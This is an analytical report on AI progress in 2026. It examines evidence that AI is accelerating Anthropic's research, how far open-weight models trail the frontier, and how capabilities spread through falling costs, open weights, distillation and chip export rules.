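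Research labour is only one input to better methods. If labour and experiments matter equally and experimental compute stays on trend, as in the square-root case above, labour has to rise by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times. Diminishing returns then raise the requirement, because several months of faster progress use up more of the easy ideas. Cotra therefore puts the speed-up needed by October at perhaps tenfold.

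The result depends heavily on the weight given to labour. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour's weight in research were also a third, the requirement would be the cube of Cotra's 2 to 3 times, or 8 to 27 times, even before accounting for diminishing returns.

According to The Indian Express, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model said in informal polls that they were on average 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cotra notes that this agrees with the tenfold estimate. But METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and because a company does not speed up as much as its individual staff do.

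Past surveys give more reason for doubt. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and criticised the staff survey behind it for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. In a separate survey by METR (2026), technical workers estimated that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3-fold in March 2025 and twofold a year later. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated their gains. In METR's 2025 experiment with experienced programmers, AI slowed them down. The surveys are therefore evidence of a large and rising benefit, but the figure of 12 adds little to what the AECI trend already implies.

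### Whether Anthropic was catching up

A ratio of 1.9 can come from fast recent progress or slow earlier progress. METR lists reasons why Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If, for example, the earlier rate was a quarter below what the company could normally sustain, the true acceleration would be about 1.4-fold.

Anthropic's safety policy uses a stricter comparison. It defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and requires that AI plausibly caused the change. Shortly before METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that the company has already crossed it. Either way, progress is close to twice a fast baseline, so a slow start is unlikely to explain the result.

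The timing is also evidence against catching up as the main cause. A company that gains by copying what its rivals already know should slow down once it catches up, yet Anthropic's scores kept rising quickly with three internal models that were better than any public one. Catching up could more easily explain part of the jump in late 2025, when METR also thought causes other than AI played a large role.

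AECI also has weaknesses. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its internal benchmarks than to public ones, which would inflate their AECI scores. It also suggests, as Todd does, that an unusually large training run may explain the fast progress, in which case later models would return to a slower pace. The later internal models did not, and METR's compute data also count against this explanation. Tuning to internal benchmarks remains possible, and METR acknowledges that an index of easily checked tasks may overstate progress elsewhere. But METR also saw cases in which AECI had grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work.

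### Whether rising inputs explain the acceleration

Another explanation is that Anthropic progressed faster because it spent more. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, reports that sceptics including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind criticised the lack of published evidence or pointed out that spending on compute seems to be growing even faster than capabilities. On this view, more money buys more experiments, which bring faster progress, so a feedback loop isn't needed to explain it.

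METR's finding on training compute answers only part of this, because a company can also spend more on experiments. Labour and experiments count equally in Cotra's calculation, so experimental compute alone would have had to reach 4 to 9 times its previous trend to explain the whole acceleration. If it were at twice its trend, it would explain part of the acceleration, and labour would need to rise only 2 to 4.5 times to explain the rest. METR saw Anthropic's compute figures and still attributed most of the acceleration to AI, but readers cannot check how it separated the effect of AI from that of compute.

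AI's contribution to research can grow because the models improve or because the company runs more copies of them, but only better models count as feedback from capability. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in the share of research compute spent on coding agents shows how much running more copies can add. Once that share is above 1%, another 100-fold increase is impossible because it would push the share past 100%. If much of Anthropic's speed-up came from a similar shift, it was partly a one-time gain.

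More spending can be part of a slower loop, though. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which help to produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to their model and show that it lowers the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration. Unlike software improvements, the loop depends on building data centres and chip factories, so the limits on compute growth around 2030 apply to it directly.

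### Whether the loop is strong enough to sustain itself

Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects it to eventually improve itself autonomously. But he estimates that this feedback loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and he expects diminishing returns to prevent runaway improvement unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough.

Part of his evidence is about autonomy. OpenAI's agents succeeded without help on only 86% of research tasks that would take a person under 15 minutes, and autonomous research would require them to chain together many tasks, some lasting weeks or months. An Anthropic chart shows AI collaborating on or leading more than 90% of research tasks but completing none on its own. These results are strong evidence that people were still essential to research in 2026, but weaker evidence about acceleration, because METR found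 that Anthropic's speedup came mainly from AI assisting people. In its May review, METR had already criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

The estimates of the loop's strength, G, can be compared using 1/(1 − G), which gives the long-run effect of a loop too weak to sustain itself. The table assumes that Naam measures strength on the same scale as the others. For METR, it counts only the share of the acceleration attributed to AI, which is 80%.

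| Source | Strength of the loop (1 sustains itself) | Pace relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.1 to 1.25 times |
| METR's AECI result | About 0.4 (0.3 to 0.6) | 1.7 times (1.4 to 2.4) |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 0.56 | 2.3 times |

METR's result is hard to reconcile with a loop as weak as Naam's, unless much of the speed-up came from a one-time increase in the use of AI. It also does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining, because a loop below the threshold could produce any acceleration in METR's interval while compute and staff keep growing. This calculation assumes that progress has settled at its new pace, which is doubtful after only a year.

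It also assumes that G is constant, but G probably rises as AI takes over more kinds of research work. Because the effect is 1/(1 − G), the same increase in G matters more the closer G is to 1. Going from 0.4 to 0.6 raises the pace from 1.7 to 2.5 times the rate without feedback, while going from 0.6 to 0.8 raises it to 5 times. Diminishing returns and scarce experiments lower G. If G is rising on balance, the growth rate of AECI would keep increasing while compute and staff grow at their usual rates. If AI has instead given Anthropic a one-time boost, AECI growth should fall back towards its old rate as the easy gains run out.

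## How far other developers trail the leaders

A developer's lag is how long it trails the leader in time, and the performance gap is the difference in their models' ability on a given day. If Anthropic has progressed about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, a company that stays six months behind it now has a larger performance gap than it used to. Most published estimates give the lag, and most compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private.

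### How lag and performance gap come apart

A follower with a lag of L months is where the frontier was L months ago, and the frontier has kept moving since then. So

performance gap = lag × the frontier's average speed over that time

If a developer trails the frontier by L months and the frontier's time horizon doubles every d months, the frontier's horizon is 2^(L/d) times as long as the follower's. With a six-month lag, it is 1.9 times as long at METR's long-run pace of one doubling every 196 days, and 4.1 times as long at the fastest recent pace of one doubling every 89 days.

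Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found that AI models' time horizon on offensive cybersecurity tasks has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. It also found that open models trail closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. That lag is about one doubling, so the best open models can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models can.

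The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model, in July 2026. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged it to be at least four months behind the leaders, and probably six. thezvi wrote that this was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

A new release can sharply change the gap in scores while barely changing the lag in time. When Moonshot released its earlier Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, the model was 6.1 ECI points below GPT-5.4 Pro in Epoch AI's data. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points but lengthened the lag by only three days.

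### The measurements made in 2026

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses to put models from different years on a common scale.

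Epoch AI measured the lag using ECI and averaged it over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it recalculated the index many times from resampled benchmark scores. The closed model was not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

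In *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, fitted trends to METR's time horizons for open and closed models.

Two other estimates cover only cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives the results for GLM-5.2, made by the Chinese company Z.ai, and for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* places the newer GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of the index.

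| Source | Scale | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |
| Raschka | Progress Index | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Epoch AI | ECI | Best on each day, January to May | 4 months |
| Mozilla | METR's time horizon | Fitted trend | 4.4 months |
| UK AISI | Cybersecurity tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
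| Barry | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag is probably too low, even on its own scale. The lag rises to six months if an open model must score strictly higher, rather than plausibly tie. The average performance gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier rose from 150.0 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, or about 1.1 points a month. At that rate, an 8-point gap is a lag of about seven months.

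Mozilla estimates that closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months and open models' every 3.9 months. At the closed models' rate, a lag of 4.4 months means their horizons are 1.74 times as long as those of open models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But that forecast probably relies on very few open models. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the makers of WeirdML, could find no METR test of a Chinese model after Kimi K2's in November 2025.

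Some developers of closed models trail the leaders by much less than open-weight developers do. Meta's Muse Spark scored 155.1 on ECI in April 2026, about what Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. The figures for open-weight models therefore measure how soon a capability becomes available to everyone, and a second or third company may have it earlier.

### Why the estimates disagree

The choice of test alone can change the measured lag several-fold. DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026 and presented it as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matched V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, using Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model on cybersecurity, software, mathematics, science and abstract reasoning, and found it closer to GPT-5, according to The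 Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

| Test of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own report | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| UK AISI, short cybersecurity tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated network attack | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
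| CAISI, five fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |

Some of these organisations have an interest in the answer. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda, and Mozilla's chief technology officer has called its own report partly advocacy for open models. But UK AISI's two results for the same model differ by two months or more, so much of the spread between estimates must come from the tests.

Open models are strong in some fields and weak in others. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that the open model Kimi K3 took first place in a contest where people vote on website code. But it scored about 39% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%.

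The gap also varies within cybersecurity. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding software vulnerabilities, just ahead of Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working attack, it scored 54.4% against 78.0% for Mythos 5. All three models scored within a point of one another on the first test, so that test may have been too easy to reveal differences between them.

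Developers also tune their models to popular tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public benchmarks with results on eight private ones, whose questions developers cannot download. For each score level, it counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to reach that level. Open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the private ones. The most likely explanation is that open-weight developers train on benchmark questions, or similar material, more than closed developers do. If so, the lag on real work may be longer still, because even private benchmarks favour the kind of task that developers train on.

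Some flaws in the private tests, by contrast, may make their estimate of the lag somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faulty set-ups can lower the scores. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could raise its own scores. Still, Epoch AI considers its ECI-based lag an underestimate because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

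The measured lag also depends on the date of comparison. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, it matched Claude Fable 5.1, released 64 days earlier. No better open model appeared in the next 29 days, so by 3 December the lag was 93 days. If a follower releases a model every 100 days and each is 64 days behind on arrival, its lag ranges from 64 to 164 days and averages 114. Estimates made on release days, such as most of Raschka's, are therefore shorter than daily averages such as Epoch AI's.

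Finally, all these estimates measure the lag behind the best public models. Raschka and Epoch AI both point out that developers may have had better models in private, and METR saw three such models at Anthropic in 2026. If Anthropic had a model as good as Fable 5.1 two months before releasing it, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release was about four months instead of two. Moonshot must also have finished its model some time before publishing the weights, so a fair comparison of the two companies' abilities would use completion dates for both, which outsiders rarely know. For the question of when the public can download a capability, the right date for the follower is when it released the weights, but the leader's private models still count.

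### Benchmarks and their eras

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) reject measuring all models on one set of benchmarks. They argue that every benchmark belongs to an era, because developers train for it until it saturates and people then lose interest.

They distinguish three eras: early scaling, reasoning and agentic. For each, they ran the main models on the benchmarks that mattered at the time. For the first era, they compared Meta's open-weight Llama 2 with GPT-3.5 Turbo on benchmarks that included school mathematics problems and short programming exercises. They conclude that the gap moves in cycles, in which a leading company finds a new method and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and catch up. The time open models took to match an era's first closed model halved with each new era.

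The cycle helps explain why estimates made a few months apart can disagree without either being wrong. The halving is less certain, because three eras give only two comparisons and Cloutier and colleagues chose the models and benchmarks partly by judgement. Matching the first model of an era is also easier than matching the frontier, which keeps moving. DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, 130 days after o1-preview's release, but by then OpenAI had already announced the stronger o3. Followers could therefore copy each new method faster than the last and still trail the best model by the same amount of time.

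### Having the weights and being able to run them

Few people can run the largest open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its download is about 1.56 terabytes, compressed to roughly 4.5 bits per parameter, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. A computer has to hold all of this in the fast memory of its AI chips to answer at a useful speed.

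The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, say the model needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and several machines for a service with many users. Split across eight chips, the weights alone take up 195 gigabytes on each, several times the memory of any consumer graphics card. Mozilla's configuration lists 64 or more chips, probably because it is meant for serving the model, whereas eight is the minimum for starting it.

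Smaller models are further behind. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in September 2026, Kimi K3 trailed the top model by three points, the best open-weight model that fits on one server trailed by 10, and the best that fits on one chip trailed by 23. Even the smaller models can need expensive hardware. Inkling-Small, by the American company Thinking Machines, fits on one data-centre chip but needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory.

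The lag for someone with a home computer is therefore longer than any in the table of measurements. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the frontier within a year. That finding is more than a year old, and the largest models have grown since.

Most users don't need to own the hardware, because many companies run open-weight models and sell access. UK AISI estimated that a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost about $46 at Z.ai's advertised prices, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run with DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $1.19. The hardware requirement therefore matters most to people who want to run a model privately, to protect their data or avoid being watched. An organisation that can rent a few servers can still run one privately.

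### Whether the lag is shrinking

Several measurements by the summer of 2026 suggested that followers were catching up. yaroslavvb found that the lag on the Intelligence Index had peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had since fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months. UK AISI estimated that the lag for open models in cybersecurity fell from 6 to 10 months in January to September 2025 to between 4 and 7 months by July 2026.

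Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a blog post by a company that runs AI models for customers, extended the trend on the same index in a straight line and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on that date. The two used different indices, but a three-month lag is far from parity on either. Any shrinking lag reaches zero if extended in a straight line, so the forecast was weak evidence about whether followers could draw level.

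Other evidence had suggested even before the summer that the gap was widening. *How far behind are open models?* found that open models' lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and then grew on both private and public benchmarks. CAISI also found a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while the Intelligence Index showed a roughly steady one. Epoch AI's average gap was 3 months, or 7 ECI points, for January 2023 to October 2025, and 4 months, or 8 points, for early 2026. The confidence interval for the newer gap includes 7 points, so this increase is weak evidence of widening.

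The way researchers date a lag can create a false trend. If they date each lag by the closed model's release, recent lags will look short however slowly open models are catching up. In December 2026, for example, a level that a closed model first reached in August counts only if an open model has already matched it, so every lag for August is four months or less. *How far behind are open models?* avoids this by dating each lag by the open model's release, but its lags still describe only the levels that open models have matched.

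Some of the highest capability levels took longer to match. UK AISI warned that its figure of 4 to 7 months did not predict how soon open models would repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Later in July, UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps and the American models 28.5, though Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

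There is little evidence that the lag has grown since the summer. On Raschka's measure, it shortened from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro, and later rose to 93 only because time passed. Barry's figure of 6 to 7 months for October is at the upper end of UK AISI's July range, but the two used different tests. GLM-5.2 was also already nearly seven months behind on UK AISI's simulated networks.

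The performance gap is just as hard to follow because the tests change. Kimi K3 was three points below Claude Fable 5 on the Intelligence Index in July and two points below it on 1 September. Later that month, it was nine points below the newer Fable 5.1. Tom's Hardware warns against comparing these figures because Artificial Analysis changed the tests in between.

The 2026 data therefore suggest that the best open-weight models trail the leaders by roughly two to six months on public general tests and by up to ten months on private ones. The lag has shown no firm trend since the summer. The gap in ability may still have widened, because the leading models have been improving faster. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368. Testers could settle the matter by running each major open and closed model on the same private tasks when it is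 released.

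## How capabilities pass from the leaders to other developers

A developer that wants to match the best models of six months ago has an easier task than the leader had. Training such a model has become cheaper, and the leader has already shown that the result is possible. The developer may also be able to download a similar model, hire people who know the methods, or train on the outputs of the leader's model. Governments and leading companies can block only some of these channels.

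### Falling costs

Better chips and better methods make it cheaper every year to train a model to a given level. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They express the relationship as

performance = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, f_h converts that money into a number of calculations, and f_a converts the calculations into performance. Better chips raise f_h and better methods raise f_a.

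Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets more performance from a given budget.

Suppose the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls threefold a year. This assumption is cautious compared with the estimates of algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which leave out the savings from better chips.

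| Years from now | Cost of a model that costs $100 million today | What $100 million buys, at today's prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | $300 million |
| 2 | $11 million | $900 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $2.7 billion |

After about two years and one month, a developer with $10 million can afford to train a model that costs $100 million today. By then, a leader that still spends $100 million is training models that would cost $1 billion today, so old capabilities spread while the leader keeps reaching new ones first. Pilz and colleagues expect the leader to lose this advantage only where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so later developers could match the best ones.

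In practice, leaders also raise their training budgets, recently by about 3.5-fold a year. If the follower's budget stays at $10 million, the leader's advantage grows from tenfold to 35-fold within a year. If both budgets rise 3.5-fold, the advantage stays tenfold and the follower trails by about a year, because lower costs and higher spending together advance the frontier by a factor of 10.5 in that time. A follower can therefore keep a constant lag only if its spending grows as fast as the leader's.

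### What held back the copies of GPT-3

The model of Pilz and colleagues assumes that money for compute is the only obstacle. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier, examined what the obstacles were in practice by studying OpenAI's GPT-3 and eight similar language models.

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. But no developer deliberately reproduced GPT-3 and shared the weights until Meta did so with OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper.

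| | GPT-3 (May 2020) | OPT-175B (May 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| Compute cost including experiments and failed attempts | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

These are rough estimates, and the 90% interval for GPT-3's total runs from $15 million to $130 million. The cost of the final run fell sevenfold in two years, or about 2.7-fold a year, which is close to the rate in the example above. Part of the saving came from newer Nvidia chips, which could be up to six times as efficient.

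Compute was the main obstacle for most followers. In an average project it cost about 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the training text. The next obstacle was expertise, which could partly replace compute. Cottier estimated that a developer with a total compute budget of $2 million would have needed talent and hardware that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With $10 million, it could have afforded more mistakes and managed with about four people who had two years of relevant experience between them. Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or independent group had publicly built such a model on its own in the first two years. EleutherAI, an independent group, had tried to replicate GPT-3 and failed.

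Google and DeepMind already had the chips, engineers and data to build a model like GPT-3, but they had not realised how useful it would be, or how predictably models improve as they get larger.

Data and methods did not hold followers back much, but most of the methods were public at the time. Developers have since become more secretive, so a lack of know-how may be a bigger obstacle now than these cases suggest.

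### Methods, staff and proof that something works

OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues concluded that by then efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies.

Keeping methods secret probably delays other developers by months rather than years. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have made one of the same discoveries after about six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

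A leader also helps other developers when it shows that a method works. In Cottier's cases, publicity about what GPT-3 could do sped up the spread of capabilities more than any other factor. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running time that others soon matched once one person had achieved it. Academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with little public information. Other developers also copied OpenAI's o1 quickly, some with several times less training compute.

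A demonstration can also change what a company works on. According to a source quoted in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion and air taxis before ChatGPT convinced its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, that language models were a good bet. The source thought that without ChatGPT the company would probably be working on self-driving cars. One person's guess is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with what held back Google and DeepMind. Leaders cannot prevent their models from influencing other companies in this way while they release or even demonstrate them.

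It is less clear that staff moves help followers. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral AI, but the leading developers also hire from smaller companies and universities, and they pay more. Epoch AI estimates that early-career salaries at OpenAI and Anthropic are about twice those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for purchasing power.

Other developers can also buy the datasets and reinforcement-learning environments (simulated tasks in which models practise) that the leaders bought. Leading developers pay a premium for the newest ones, but ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, reports that suppliers often sell them more widely and far more cheaply some months later.

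Espionage could be faster than any of these, since a thief who copies a model's weights does not have to train anything. Outsiders cannot estimate well how much it contributes, because successful thefts may never become public.

### Open weights

A developer that downloads an open-weight model avoids the cost of training one from scratch. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models private, so open weights mostly pass capabilities from one follower to another. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs* reports unverified claims from people at Chinese laboratories that Moonshot built Kimi 2.5 on DeepSeek V3 and Z.ai built GLM 5 on DeepSeek V3.2. One person said that months of in-house experiments could still produce a worse result than waiting for DeepSeek's next release.

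Capabilities also pass back to Western companies. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* describes Western developers lawfully training Chinese open-weight models further, including some whose makers had allegedly learned from American models without permission.

How far capabilities spread through open models depends on a few companies that have changed their policies before. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released R1. Alibaba has become less open and offers its larger Qwen 4 model only as a service.

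### Distillation

Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, described distillation as prompting one model and training another on its outputs. Many uses are legitimate. Companies distil their own large models into smaller ones, and the Allen Institute for AI used distillation for its open model Olmo 3. The dispute is about developers that train on a competitor's outputs in breach of its terms of use.

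Distillation saves compute because a follower can skip much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, in which a model may need many attempts at a hard problem before one succeeds. A follower that has the stronger model's worked solution can train on it directly. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that American developers now use more than half of their compute for techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, so followers can skip more of this work than before.

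DeepSeek's experiments show what distillation can do and where it is less effective. The company trained smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on R1's outputs. Epoch AI compares the results on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
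| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The large distilled model came fairly close to its teacher, but the smallest scored less than half as high on AIME. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, says that how well distillation works depends on how many outputs the follower obtains and how much compute it has to train on them. Distillation therefore reduces the need for chips but does not eliminate it.

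Anthropic says Chinese companies have collected Claude's outputs on a large scale. In February 2026 it reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September it linked more than 180 million messages over five months to five Chinese companies. Anthropic competes with these companies, and it made its own judgment about which exchanges counted as distillation.

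How much distillation contributed to Chinese models is disputed. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outputs from frontier models give reasoning training a very good start but are far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* says the campaigns in Anthropic's February report probably had very mixed effects, because distillation helps much more with some skills than with others. Epoch AI agrees that followers still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning for their models to reason well across many kinds of task.

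### Whether followers can make up for a shortage of chips

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Epoch AI asked whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could close such a gap by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or distilling their models. It judged each approach by whether it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one, because if both become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

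Invention favors the leaders, who can run more experiments and have developed most of the major innovations, including reasoning models. A shortage of chips does push other developers to save compute, and DeepSeek has produced important efficiency methods.

Copying helps followers somewhat more, but the leaders can copy too, especially from open models. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leaders would make further progress in that time. Followers that copy well should also need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, which is too little data to show whether it holds generally.

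Distillation favours followers, because the leaders have no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation makes compute go several times as far across a broad range of skills, but not ten times. It concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, though it says its evidence is limited.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimates that distillation cuts the lead of top US laboratories over Chinese ones by about 6.5 months, according to ChinaTalk. IFP starts from the US laboratories' roughly 16-fold advantage in compute, which counts the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute, this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. IFP's estimate of how much distillation shortens that lead draws partly on DeepSeek's R1 experiments. The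 remaining 6.5 months are close to the seven-month average lag on Epoch AI's index. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares the effect of distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips, which would cut a 16-fold gap to a fourfold one.

The growth rates of compute and methods allow a rough check. If a follower always has a sixteenth of the leader's compute and uses the same methods, its lag is the time the leader's effective compute takes to grow 16-fold. Training compute grows fivefold a year. If better methods multiply its effect by m each year,

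lag in months = 12 · ln 16 / ln(5m)

The table uses three values of m from the range of published estimates. The last column replaces 16 with 4 to show the effect of distillation that cuts the compute needed to a quarter.

| Yearly gain from methods (m) | Lag caused by 16 times less compute | Months that distillation recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 13.2 | 6.6 |
| 3.5-fold | 11.6 | 5.8 |
| 10-fold | 8.5 | 4.3 |

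IFP's figures fit the lower estimates of algorithmic progress. If methods improve tenfold a year, distillation is worth about four months. The fourfold saving is also uncertain. It agrees with Epoch AI's "several-fold", but both estimates draw on the R1 experiments, so they are not independent. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation.

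A lag calculated from compute alone also assumes that followers know the leaders' methods. A developer that had to discover those methods itself would be more than 13 months behind. Published research, staff moves and proof that something works may therefore help followers a good deal in ways that IFP's estimate does not count.

### The restrictions of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, the US government and the leading developers tried to close two of the channels at once.

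Chinese companies could not legally buy the most advanced American chips, but they could rent them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how data centres in Southeast Asia grew to meet this demand, and 80,000 Hours considers renting the largest of China's routes to American chips. On 19 November the US Commerce Department issued a rule that requires suppliers to have a licence if a data centre anywhere will give companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to computing power above a set limit. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as the equivalent of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, 750 of these chips would need about five months to repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a model from January 2025. The rule therefore allows small training runs but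 not frontier ones.

Anthropic and OpenAI have made distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect attempts to extract it. Anthropic said its measures had so far cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, at a possible cost of 5 to 7% of its revenue. OpenAI said its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%.

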